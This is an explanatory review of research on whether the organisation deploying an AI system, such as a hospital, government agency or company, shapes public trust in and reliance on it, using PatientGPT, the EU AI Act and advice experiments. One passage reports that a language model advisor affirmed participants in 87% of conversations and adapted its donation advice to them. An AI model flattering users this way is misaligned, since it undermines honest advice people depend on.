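# How the Identity of an AI's Deployer Shapes Public Willingness to Rely on It

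## What is an AI's deployer, and how is reliance on AI measured?

The deployer of an AI system is the person or organisation that uses it under its own authority, such as a hospital that offers its patients a chatbot or a tax office that runs software to pick returns for audit. The deployer is often a different organisation from the developer, which built the system. People usually know the deployer's name before they know anything about the system's accuracy. Researchers in psychology, economics and political science have therefore asked whether the deployer's name alone affects how readily people approve of a system or how closely they follow its advice. Older experiments on whether people prefer human or algorithmic advice mostly left the deployer out.

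In April 2026, Hartford HealthCare, a health system in Connecticut, was about to launch a chatbot called PatientGPT. Padmanabhan Premkumar, who heads its medical group, argued that patients were better off with a health system "that they trust rather than a random chatbot". Palmer (2026), in *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role*, also reported that little was then known about the chatbot's performance. Testers who deliberately tried to make it fail had succeeded in 8.5% of high-risk scenarios, but Hartford's study did not specify the scenarios, so outside researchers could not tell whether that rate was good or bad. A pilot had covered 400 real conversations. By August, according to HealthTech's *Moving Toward a More Seamless Patient Experience With AI* (2026), Hartford was on track to invite more than a million adults to try the chatbot by the end of the year, most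 of whom would have little besides the hospital's name to judge it by.

### The organisations behind one chatbot

K Health, a clinical AI company in which Hartford owns a stake, built PatientGPT. The chatbot runs on Google Cloud and, if the patient agrees, reads their medical record, which Hartford keeps in software from Epic, a records company. Neither Palmer nor HealthTech names the language model it uses. Other hospitals disclose more about the model. Vanderbilt Health, in Tennessee, says that its assistant, which helps patients write fuller messages to their doctors, uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

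A hospital chatbot that a contractor builds on a commercial model has several parties behind it, and they control different things. The model developer trains the general-purpose language model and decides when to change it. The contractor turns that model into a product. PatientGPT, for example, includes clinical flowcharts that steer the conversation once a patient starts describing symptoms. The deployer decides whether to offer the product, to whom, and with what checks. At launch, Hartford planned to have clinicians read about 20 random conversations a day while a separate AI agent reviewed all of them. An owner has a financial stake in the product's success, and here the deployer is also a part-owner of the contractor. A regulator sets and enforces rules but doesn't run the product.

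It matters which of these parties a patient has in mind. A hospital's good reputation may be decent evidence that someone will follow up when the chatbot flags an emergency, but it is much weaker evidence that the language model will not invent a symptom, because the hospital did not train the model.

Public accounts make the roles hard to tell apart. Palmer describes PatientGPT as K Health's work, while the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026) credits the health system with creating it "through a collaboration" with K Health. In August 2026, Atlantic Health in New Jersey also launched a PatientGPT with K Health, which it markets to patients under the Atlantic name (Pennic, 2026, *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart*). Patients in Newark and Hartford may therefore be trusting two different institutions while using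 much the same software. *Accountability for large language models in health care* proposes that hospitals adopt a charter before deployment that names the responsible parties at the vendor, at the institution and in the department that uses the tool.

### Provider and deployer in the EU's AI Act

European law draws a similar but not identical distinction. Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. Someone who types their own symptoms into a chatbot at home is therefore not a deployer. An amending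 law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, did not change either definition.

Whether an organisation is a deployer depends mainly on what "authority" over an AI system means. The European Commission interprets the term in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind courts. On the Commission's reading, an organisation has authority over a system when it takes responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how people use it and its outputs, even if the organisation does not control the technology. A hospital that brings in contractors to operate a chatbot on its behalf and under its responsibility is still the deployer, and its employees do not become separate deployers. A company that orders an advertisement from an agency, and has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI to make it, is not a deployer.

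One organisation can be both a deployer and a provider. If Hartford operated in the EU, it would be a deployer and very probably a provider too, because it had a chatbot developed and offers it under its own name. A hospital can therefore be a provider under the Act without having developed the software itself.

### Trust, acceptance and reliance

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to a system or an institution because you expect it to act in your interest. Acceptance is stated approval of a system's use, whether or not the person would use it themselves. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which a person's decision or belief follows the AI's output.

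Trust, approval and reliance can each occur without the others. A patient may trust her hospital and never open its chatbot. A taxpayer may approve of software that picks returns for audit without ever receiving advice from it. A nurse who opposed the purchase of a triage tool, and still doubts it, may follow its score because the ward is full and nobody else is available to ask. Philosophers have a further reason to separate trust from reliance. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), drawing on Duran and Pozzi, explains that people can rely on a thing simply because it has behaved regularly so far, whereas trust often involves an expectation of goodwill and shared norms. This difference matters for deployers in particular because it makes more sense to ask whether a hospital or an insurer means well than to ask the same of a tool such as a spreadsheet.

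Researchers do not use "trust" and "reliance" consistently. In a survey of economics experiments, Irlenbusch uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty and limited control. He notes that experimenters rarely observe trust directly and instead measure behavior such as disclosing data, delegating a decision or taking advice. These measures can mislead. In one experiment he reviews, by Ackfeld and Güth, people became more willing to share personal information when they had strategic reasons to do so and could compare themselves with peers. That may reflect competitive pressure rather than confidence in whoever collected the data. A finding that people "trust" a public agency's AI more than a company's could be based on a survey question or on whether participants revised a forecast, so readers have to check which measure the study used.

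Records of real conversations have the same problem. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) had a language model classify 368,644 replies that users gave to checkable statements or recommendations from AI assistants. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user carried on, which Biswas and Lin label "accepting", though this does not mean the user approved of the system's use. Some of those users presumably believed the answer, while others may have looked it up elsewhere first. Researchers cannot tell from a transcript which users did which, or what any of them went on to decide.

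To judge whether the reliance was a good idea, a researcher also needs to know how reliable the system was, which is the subject of calibrated trust.

### Weight of advice

The most common behavioural measure comes from a procedure that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant estimates some quantity, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covered:

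weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first guesses 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarizes this research as showing that people generally stick too closely to their own first estimates.

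An experimenter can test for a deployer effect by giving all participants the same advice and randomly varying who they are told runs the AI. Suppose everyone first estimates 40 and then sees the AI's advice of 60. Participants told that a public hospital runs the AI give a final estimate of 50 on average, and those told that an insurer runs it give 46. The mean weights on the advice are 0.5 and 0.3, so the deployer effect is 0.2. Because both groups saw the same advice and were assigned at random, the stated deployer is the only systematic difference that could explain the gap.

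Both conditions are easy to miss in practice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) ran a forecasting game in which 69 participants received advice under three descriptions: a city's own decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), an outside personal assistant, and a human expert. This is close to a comparison of deployers, but each source came with different forecasting tasks, in the same order for everybody, so the tasks could just as well explain any difference between sources. Liu and Sinchaisri say explicitly that the comparison does not isolate the effect of a label.

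Their results also show how much depends on the arithmetic.

| Source of the advice | Pooled weight | Weight of advice, averaged by participant |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The city's system ranks first in one column and last in the other, though both use the same data. The pooled method fits a single weight to all the rounds together, which counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap between first estimate and advice. Suppose one round has a gap of 10 and a weight of 0.2, and another has a gap of 100 and a weight of 0.8. The plain average is 0.5, but the pooled figure is about 0.79, because the second round counts a hundred times as much as the first. Both methods are valid, but a claim that people rely more on one source than another should hold under both, and here it does not. The sample is also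 small. The 95% interval for the city system's pooled weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79, so wide that most deployer effects one might hope to find could go undetected.

The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and it is unstable when the two are close. A participant who guesses 58, sees 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of −1.5, though she moved by only three units. Researchers usually discard rounds with small gaps or cut the ratios off at 0 and 1. Yes-or-no decisions have no distance to measure, so researchers can record only whether people switch. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed advice only when it contradicted the participant's first answer, because in a small trial with ten students nobody had changed an answer the advice agreed with.

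A high weight of advice does not show why someone moved toward the advice, or whether doing so improved their answer. The measure also covers only advice that the participant has already seen. Liu and Sinchaisri studied whether people obtain advice at all by making them type a code to see what the personal assistant recommended. With a four-character code, participants obtained the advice in 50.7% of rounds. With ten characters and eight seconds to type them, the figure fell to 19.6%, and more than half of the attempts failed. If a deployer's name mainly affects whether people open the chatbot, a standard weight-of-advice experiment will not measure that effect.

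### Vignette and conjoint experiments

Much of the evidence on deployers comes from surveys that measure acceptance rather than reliance. In a vignette experiment, each respondent reads a short description of a situation in which researchers randomly vary one or more details. Half might read that a public hospital uses AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and half that a private company does so. Everyone then rates how acceptable this is, perhaps from 1 to 7. If the average is 4.8 for the hospital and 4.1 for the company, naming the company instead of the hospital lowered acceptance by 0.7 points.

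Vignettes are inexpensive, and they can cover uses of AI that do not exist yet or would be unethical to stage. Their main weakness is that respondents fill in whatever the text leaves out. "A private company" may bring to mind weaker privacy rules or a profit motive, and the 0.7 points then reflect all of these assumptions. That may suit a researcher studying how people react to a name in ordinary life, but not one studying whether they would still object if they knew the privacy rules were identical. Respondents who read about "the hospital's AI" may also assume that the hospital built it.

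A conjoint experiment addresses part of this by stating more details and varying them all at once. Respondents see profiles of AI systems, often two side by side, in a table whose rows might give who runs the system, who developed it, how accurate it is and whether a human reviews its decisions. A computer selects each entry at random. Respondents choose between the profiles or rate each one, and they repeat the task several times. Because the deployer and developer can have separate rows, a conjoint experiment can measure their effects separately, which a one-sentence vignette generally cannot.

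The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the average change in approval when one feature changes and the others vary at random. For a company compared with a public agency, it is

AMCE = Σ p(x) × [approval(company, x) − approval(agency, x)]

where x stands for a combination of the other features and p(x) for how often that combination turns up. Suppose there is only one other feature, human review, and approval comes out like this:

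| | Human review | No human review |
|---|---|---|
| Public agency | 70% | 50% |
| Private company | 60% | 30% |

The company loses 10 points with review and 20 points without it. The AMCE is therefore −15 points if half of the profiles include review and −11 if 90% of them do, even though respondents' views are the same in both cases. Because the AMCE depends on the mix of profiles the researcher chose, it applies outside the study only as far as that mix is realistic.

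The AMCE also doesn't measure how many people prefer each option. Suppose 100 people choose between an agency's system and a company's. Thirty always choose the agency's, and the other seventy choose the company's 55% of the time. The agency's system is then chosen 61.5% of the time, so the agency has a positive AMCE relative to the company, even though most of the group prefers the company.

The larger limit of both kinds of survey is that they record only stated preferences. Respondents don't make an initial estimate and then receive advice that might change it. The surveys also display the deployer's name prominently, whereas a patient with stomach pain may not notice whose logo is on the screen. A respondent who marks a company's triage system as unacceptable might use it that evening if it were the quickest way to reach a doctor.

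## Do people prefer human or algorithmic advice when no deployer is named?

Researchers first studied how people respond to algorithms in forecasting experiments, and the two best-known sets of results seem to contradict each other. In one, people turn away from an algorithm that forecasts better than they do. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment even when the algorithm does at least as well. In the other, people show algorithm appreciation, giving advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm than when they think it comes from a person. Most of these experimenters never told participants whose algorithm they were dealing with, which limits how far the results apply to chatbots deployed by hospitals or insurers.

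### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) examined why experts and laypeople often refused to use simple statistical formulas for forecasting. Psychologists had repeatedly shown since the 1950s that these formulas forecast better than human experts, by about 10% on average in a review of 136 studies of health and behaviour. In the first of the paper's five studies, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as MBA admissions officers. They read facts from real past students' applications and forecast how each student had done relative to classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

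Before the forecasts that counted, a quarter of the participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, a quarter watched the model make 15, a quarter did both, and a quarter did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay in ten further rounds, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Participants who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

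Those sums also mean that the model missed the target in more than eight rounds out of ten. Participants who had seen no forecasts thought it would hit the target 47% of the time. Those who had watched only the model estimated 28%, much closer to the true rate of about 18%, so watching it reduced the overestimate. But participants misjudged how the model compared with the human. Confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale when people saw its errors, while confidence in human forecasts barely changed when people saw the human's larger errors. Across the studies, participants who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in it and in the human, and they usually bet on the human.

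Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 410 people and then with 1,036, who ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Watching the model still made people less willing to bet on it, but the effect was weaker. In the larger study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. In the smaller study, the effect among people who had seen the model make better forecasts could have been due to chance. Another 354 people, who chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's instead of their own, were also less willing to bet on the model after watching it.

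Leffrang, Bösch and Müller did not find the same drop when they followed 87 people through a series of forecasts. Participants showed no aversion right after bad advice from a generally good advisor, and the estimates suggest that they relied on the algorithm more over time. The sample is too small to overturn the earlier result, but the study raises the possibility that some of the lost confidence returns, which an experiment with a single choice cannot detect.

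### The same number under two labels

In the 2015 paper, participants who had not seen the model perform tended to choose it over a human. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation* that later authors had often missed this finding and cited the paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Most of their six experiments measured the weight of advice.

In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, saw the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. The true weight was 164 pounds. Some people read that the advice was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the number was the average of 415 guesses and taking an average is a simple algorithm. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the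 advice under the algorithm label and 30% under the human one. People in advice experiments generally move 30% to 35% of the way, so 45% is unusually high.

Logg and colleagues saw the same pattern when people forecast songs' chart positions and when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another. The researchers they asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to be averse to algorithmic advice.

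### Competing judgments, expertise and the task

The results conflict partly because studies compare the algorithm with different alternatives. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for an algorithm's estimate shrank when the alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were likewise more willing to bet on the model over a stranger than over themselves. Because people favor their own estimates whoever the advisor is, someone who chooses her own estimate over an algorithm's may be overconfident rather than averse to algorithms.

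Expertise also matters. Seventy national security professionals, who made forecasts in their work, gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. But experts' willingness to accept AI advice depended on what it advised in *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, which combines two randomised experiments, a field study and interviews on investment decisions. The experts believed that AI could make good use of explicit knowledge, the sort that people can write down, but had less confidence in its use of tacit knowledge.

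The evidence on task type is less consistent. Some researchers have found that people are less averse to algorithms when a task seems more objective, which would explain why they accept a machine's weather forecasts more readily than its joke recommendations. But participants in the attraction experiment still gave the algorithm more weight, even though their task was about as subjective as forecasting can be.

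### Changing only the descriptions

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, suspected that much of the conflict between findings of algorithm aversion and appreciation came from how the advisors were described. Earlier studies that found aversion typically compared "a computer" or "an algorithm" with a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person", while those that found appreciation typically compared an algorithm with other participants in an experiment. People may therefore prefer an algorithm to a random stranger but a doctor to an algorithm, without changing their opinion of algorithms.

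To test this, the researchers ran the same experiment twice with different descriptions. Participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, answered questions with a number from 0 to 100. Some questions were analytical, such as how many of the shapes in a picture were green triangles. Others were creative, such as how many people out of 100 would find one painting more creative than another. After each answer, participants saw a suggestion and could revise their answer. Whichever advisor the suggestion supposedly came from, it was always the participant's first answer plus or minus a random number between 6 and 9, so neither advisor could be better or further from the participant's view.

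In the first experiment, the advisors were another Mechanical Turk worker and an artificial intelligence system called "Galaxy II" or "Supernova ZETA". Each had supposedly scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. In the second experiment, a group of experts with years of experience in art education and creativity replaced the worker, and an algorithm that aggregated several Mechanical Turk workers' answers replaced the AI system.

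| | Weight on the human's advice | Weight on the machine's advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker against named AI system | 0.45 | 0.57 | Appreciation |
| Experts against algorithm built from workers' answers | 0.58 | 0.45 | Aversion |

The reversal is clear but small in practice. When suggestions are about 7.5 points away, a difference of 0.12 in weight amounts to less than one point on the 100-point scale.

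A third experiment described advisors in six ways and showed each participant one human and one machine. The experts had the most influence (0.69), followed by the AI system (0.61), "a computer" (0.56), the algorithm built from workers' answers (0.51), "a person" (0.44) and the Mechanical Turk worker (0.41). On average, the influence of humans and machines did not differ detectably. A study comparing only the AI system with the worker would have found algorithm appreciation, while one comparing only the aggregating algorithm with the experts would have found algorithm aversion. Influence varied more across the human advisors than across the machines, so differences in the choice of human advisor may explain many of the earlier disagreements.

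Hou and Jung attribute these differences to perceived expertise. In the first two experiments, the advisor with more influence was also rated as more expert, and when they controlled for those ratings, the gap in influence between human and algorithmic advisors disappeared. This evidence is only suggestive, because participants rated the advisors after using the advice, and some may have rated an advisor as expert because they had just followed it.

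Another weakness is that Hou and Jung excluded most of their participants, keeping only 47 of 120 in the first experiment, 36 of 120 in the second and 129 of 408 in the third. One of their rules removed anyone who had moved far past the suggestion or far away from it. They preregistered the rule, and it probably caught people who were dragging the slider at random, but it also selected participants by the outcome under study.

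Even when a human and an algorithm are described identically, the nouns used for them suggest different levels of skill. In the first experiment, the worker and the AI system had the same credentials, and people still followed the AI more. "A computer" and "a person", which also shared a description, produced no clear difference.

### Trading control against better outcomes

People may care little whether they rely on a human or an algorithm if they know what each offers. In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) told participants how good the outcome would be with a human expert and with an algorithm, and whether they would have the final say in each case, and asked which they preferred. The three experiments each had about 210 participants (the abstract gives a total of 841, which does not match these samples). Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the expert)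 to 7 (definitely the algorithm), so an average of 4 indicates no overall preference.

| Experiment | Average preference | Variation explained by outcomes | Variation explained by control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined stock investment | 3.75 | 46% | 3% |
| Investment of a real £1 | 4.09 | 46% | under 1% |
| Imagined choice of a date | 3.50 | 18% | 28% |

Only the dating experiment produced a statistically detectable preference for the human, and that preference was easy to reverse. The average was about 3.1 when both options gave the participant the same degree of control, but it rose to 5.55 when only the algorithm left the final decision to the participant. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) had already found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

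The percentages in the table depend on the ranges the researchers chose. The investment options offered a return of either 3% or 21%, a gap large enough to outweigh most other considerations. If the returns had been 9% and 11%, control might well have mattered more. The results are better evidence that people make trade-offs than that they value profit fifteen times as much as control.

Schaap and Bosse argue against treating a preference for humans as a default that overrides everything else, but suggest that people may fall back on it in personal matters when the options are otherwise equal. They also cite Himmelstein and Budescu, who found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice does not predict how they use the advice.

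### Advice in a live conversation

Most of this evidence concerns a single number from an anonymous algorithm, but most people now get AI advice through chat. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) told participants that they might win £97 in a lottery and asked how much of it they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Their choice was binding if they won. Before deciding, about 150 people discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, the same number discussed it with another participant, and the same number received no advice.

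Participants rated the AI much more trustworthy than the human advisors, with averages of 5.64 and 4.35 on a seven-point scale. They also judged it more rational and its advice more convincing. Yet those who had talked to the AI donated £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to a person and £30.40 for those who had received no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

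The high ratings do not measure the effect of an AI label, because the two groups received different advice. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisors wrote 65. The AI also gave reasons for its recommendations far more often, and it affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. The human advisors were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of charities, much like the strangers in the 2019 experiments. Over a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human.

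The donations are also weak evidence about reliance. When advisors named an amount, it averaged about £36 for both humans and AI, so two groups who followed their advice equally closely would have donated similar amounts. When asked directly in a separate test, the model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, which suggests that it adapted to the participant in conversation. The data are also only weak evidence against a real difference between AI advice and no advice, where the gap was £4.60. The experiment does show that people can rate an AI advisor much more highly than a human one without any measurable difference in what they do.

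### What participants knew about who was behind the algorithm

| Experiments | What participants read about the algorithm | Organisation named |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, student forecasts | A sophisticated model by "thoughtful analysts" | The admissions office, as developer |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, airline forecasts | A statistical model | None in the article |
| Logg and colleagues | "An algorithm", sometimes with a note on its data | None |
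| Hou and Jung | An invented product name, or a method of aggregating answers | None |
| Schaap and Bosse | Expected outcome and degree of control | None |
| Maier and colleagues | A language model | None reported |

The one exception is the admissions office, which in the story was the participants' own office. Every participant in the student forecasts read the same thing about it, so it cannot explain why those who watched the model lost confidence, though it may have affected how much confidence they started with. Dietvorst and colleagues thought people would probably be more willing to use algorithms built by experts than by amateurs, but did not test this.

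In the earlier experiments that Hou and Jung list, only one description of a machine mentions an organisation that uses it. Bigman and Gray described "CompNet" as a supercomputer used by various government agencies and compared it with a state committee of legal and mental health experts. Participants preferred the committee. The experiment had no version in which a company or hospital used CompNet, so it is unclear whether mentioning government agencies made participants more or less favourable to it.

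Hou and Jung's third experiment comes closest to testing provenance, because it compared an AI system with an algorithm built from workers' answers. Participants gave the AI system's advice a weight of 0.61 and the algorithm's 0.51. With roughly 43 people per description, the margin of error on that gap is about 0.14, so it could be chance. The descriptions also differed in more than provenance, and participants weren't told who ran either one.

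Participants who read only "an algorithm" were not told who deployed it. Some probably didn't think about a deployer, while others may have pictured a technology company or the university team running the study, which had no obvious reason to mislead them. The trustworthiness score in Maier and colleagues' experiment included a question on whether the advisor had motives in the participant's best interest. For an AI, the answer could depend heavily on whose AI the participant thought it was.

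The average weight that people give to an unnamed deployer's algorithm is therefore a mixture:

average weight = Σ q(d) × w(d)

where q(d) is the share of participants who imagine deployer d, with "nobody in particular" as one of the possibilities, and w(d) is the average weight those participants give the advice. As with the average marginal component effect, the result depends on the mix, but here nobody knows what the mix is.

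Suppose people give a human's advice a weight of 0.35, advice from an algorithm they associate with a university 0.50, and advice from one they associate with a company 0.25. If 80% of participants imagine the university and the rest imagine the company, the algorithm's average weight is 0.45 and the researcher reports algorithm appreciation. If only 20% imagine the university, the average is 0.30 and the researcher reports algorithm aversion. The results differ even though participants' views of universities, companies and human advisors are the same in both cases.

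These numbers are invented and rest on the assumption that the deployer matters. If people would give the advice the same weight whoever ran the algorithm, the mix of deployers they imagine would make no difference. Random assignment also protects comparisons within an experiment, because participants who saw Dietvorst and colleagues' model fail should have imagined much the same deployers as those who did not. It is harder to apply these averages to a particular hospital or insurer, whose patients and customers already know its name.

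## Whom does the public trust to run AI, and does that trust carry over to the system?

Hartford based its case for PatientGPT on the assumptions that patients trust their health system more than anyone else who might offer them a chatbot, and that this trust would carry over to the software. Opinion surveys can test the first assumption, at least roughly. They are much less useful for testing the second, because a person who trusts both her hospital and its chatbot may just be trusting in general.

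### What the polls ask

Recent polls mostly concern AI in general or the companies that develop it, rather than the organisations that deploy it. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons say they are not fans of the AI giants. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, but tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025) asked 5,697 adults in Great Britain on 13 January 2025 about companies "that create artificial intelligence (AI) models". Answers were fairly spread out, with the most common of the six drawing only 30%.

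Favourability is a poor guide to trust in a particular system, because someone can dislike an AI company for its effect on jobs and still believe its chatbot about train times. YouGov has also asked British adults about trust in AI itself, and 60% said they did not trust it much or at all. No industry had more people trusting its use of AI than distrusting it. Technology came closest, at 28%, which is a little surprising given how unpopular AI developers are. Perhaps people trust technology companies' skill with AI but not their intentions.

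In October, YouGov asked people in the United States how much they would trust an AI chatbot "run by the federal government to answer your questions about ..." (*How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot*, 2026). YouGov's November question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), specifies neither a deployer nor a task. A respondent could distrust the head of an AI company and still trust a federal chatbot built on that company's model, particularly if she did not know who had built it. The answers to these two questions therefore can't be used to rank government against companies.

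Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had worsened after two years of improvement, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical, including about how businesses use it. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) described surveys in Europe and the United States in which people distrusted both AI and the executives promoting it.

Some apparent differences in trust between deployers may reflect what the AI is used for. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that 44% of US adults expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, but only 24% expect one on school education. If a poll found that people trusted a hospital's AI more than a school's, the gap might come mostly from these expectations rather than from the reputations of hospitals and schools.

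### Rankings differ between countries

Trust in AI varies widely by country. In the AI Index's comparison of workers in 2025, India and Nigeria ranked highest on both trust in AI and deliberate use of it at work, while the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany ranked low on both. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) cites the University of Melbourne and KPMG's 2025 global study for a similar pattern, with trust and acceptance often higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones.

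How people rank institutions also varies by country. *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, by Chen, Kombo and colleagues, cites a 2024 survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which more people trusted business than government in 24 of 28 countries. The gap was at least 30 percentage points in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and Colombia, but business had no lead in four countries. The paper also cites a 2024 poll about the safe use of AI, in which people in 19 of 21 countries trusted partnerships between government and business more than government alone. A finding that people prefer a public deployer to a private one, or the reverse, may therefore not hold in another country.

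Flanders and Nungsari argue that, even within a country, trust in one institution is not interchangeable with trust in another. They analysed provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, where fieldwork began in 2024 or 2025. Asked whether AI was good or bad for humanity, 57% of those who gave an opinion said good. Flanders and Nungsari then trained a model to predict each person's answer from 287 other items in the data.

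The best predictor by far was whether the person thought science and technology make the world better. Trust mattered less, and its effect depended on who was trusted. Confidence in business and in social media went with favourable predictions. After adjusting for the other factors in the model, having more confidence in government than one's compatriots could make the prediction less favourable. Combining trust in government, business and the media into one survey score would hide this difference.

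The pattern also depends on whether one compares groups or people within them. When Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values, the group with the most favourable view of AI (62%) had relatively weak confidence in institutions. Yet within some of the other groups, people who saw institutions as more legitimate were more favourable to AI. Both findings are associations, and thinking AI is "good for humanity" is very different from following a chatbot's advice. Still, they are a good reason to ask about the particular institution that will run a system.

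### From trusting an institution to trusting its AI

Trust transfer occurs when people's trust in an institution carries over to a technology it provides. It begins with what people believe about the institution. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* (2025), a study of government chatbots in China, distinguishes three such beliefs: that the institution is capable and efficient (competence), that it cares about the public's welfare (benevolence), and that it is honest and keeps its promises (integrity).

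Suppose a patient believes all of this about her hospital and learns that it has a chatbot. She knows nothing about the software, so she judges it by what she believes about the hospital. She expects that a competent hospital would have tested the chatbot properly, a benevolent one would have set it up to help her rather than to save money, and an honest one will keep its word about her medical record. Using the chatbot now seems less risky, so she trusts it more and becomes more willing to use it.

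Each of these inferences can be wrong. A hospital that is excellent at surgery may be poor at judging software. An honest hospital can keep promises only about what it controls, which usually does not include the language model. The patient may also be unsure whether the hospital vouches for the product or has only allowed its name to be used.

Researchers have found signs in several settings that trust in people or institutions carries over to AI. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* cites work by Frank and colleagues in which consumers who trusted a company more also viewed its AI services more positively, and work by Ireland in which trust in the courts predicted support for AI in legal decisions. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Aly and colleagues in which students found an AI instructor more trustworthy after a human had introduced it.

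Chen and colleagues also give two reasons why another party's backing might be persuasive. It carries information, since a trusted organisation presumably had reasons for giving it. The organisation also stands to lose something if the thing it vouches for turns out badly. During the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, higher trust in the national government was associated with visits from local community representatives, whose neighbours could punish them for spreading false information. A hospital that vouches for a contractor's chatbot could likewise lose patients. A monopoly or a tax office has less at stake, so on this account its backing should be less persuasive.

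### When distrust favours the machine

Distrust of an institution can also make its machines more attractive. People who think officials are corrupt may prefer an AI service in high-stakes matters such as allocating resources, because they expect a human official to be biased or to want a bribe (Castelo, 2024, as described in *Trusting Humans or Bots?*). Flanders and Nungsari cite Molina and Sundar, who found that distrust of humans can accompany greater trust in AI to moderate online content. *When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025) cites a related finding by Miller and Keiser that people who feel marginalised rate AI decisions above human ones.

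This only makes sense if people think the officials can't influence the machine. Someone who believes that a corrupt ministry chose the software and can adjust its settings has no reason to expect fairer treatment from the machine. Flanders and Nungsari therefore suggest that it matters whether people see AI as helping an authority they trust or as replacing one they distrust.

The two mechanisms are less opposed than they sound, and both can be at work in the same population. Take these invented trust ratings, from 1 to 7:

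| | Trust in a human official | Trust in the agency's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People who trust the agency | 6 | 5 |
| People who distrust the agency | 2 | 3 |

Trust in the agency carries over to its chatbot, which people who trust the agency rate two points higher than people who don't. But trust affects ratings of the official even more, so people who distrust the agency prefer the chatbot to the official. Detecting whether trust carries over requires comparing chatbot ratings between people with different levels of trust, whereas corruption concerns like Castelo's show up when the chatbot is compared with the official. Many apparent contradictions between studies could come from this difference in what they compare.

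### Government chatbots in China

*Trusting Humans or Bots?* reports a test of both comparisons with 318 Chinese adults. Participants read either good or bad news about the government, then imagined asking either a staff member or a chatbot on an official website for a department's office hours. They then rated how much they trusted the government and the service, how risky the service seemed, and how willing they would be to use it.

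People saw more risk in the chatbot than in human staff and were less willing to use it, but they did not trust the service detectably less. Those who trusted the government more also trusted the service more, with a direct coefficient of 0.36 on standardised scales. They also saw less risk, which accounts for a smaller indirect path of about 0.12 (the product of −0.359 and −0.344). The researchers conclude that high trust in government mitigates aversion to the chatbot. Trusting citizens were indeed more willing to use the service, but trust in government made an even bigger difference for human staff than for the chatbot, as in the invented table, so on average it did not narrow the gap between them.

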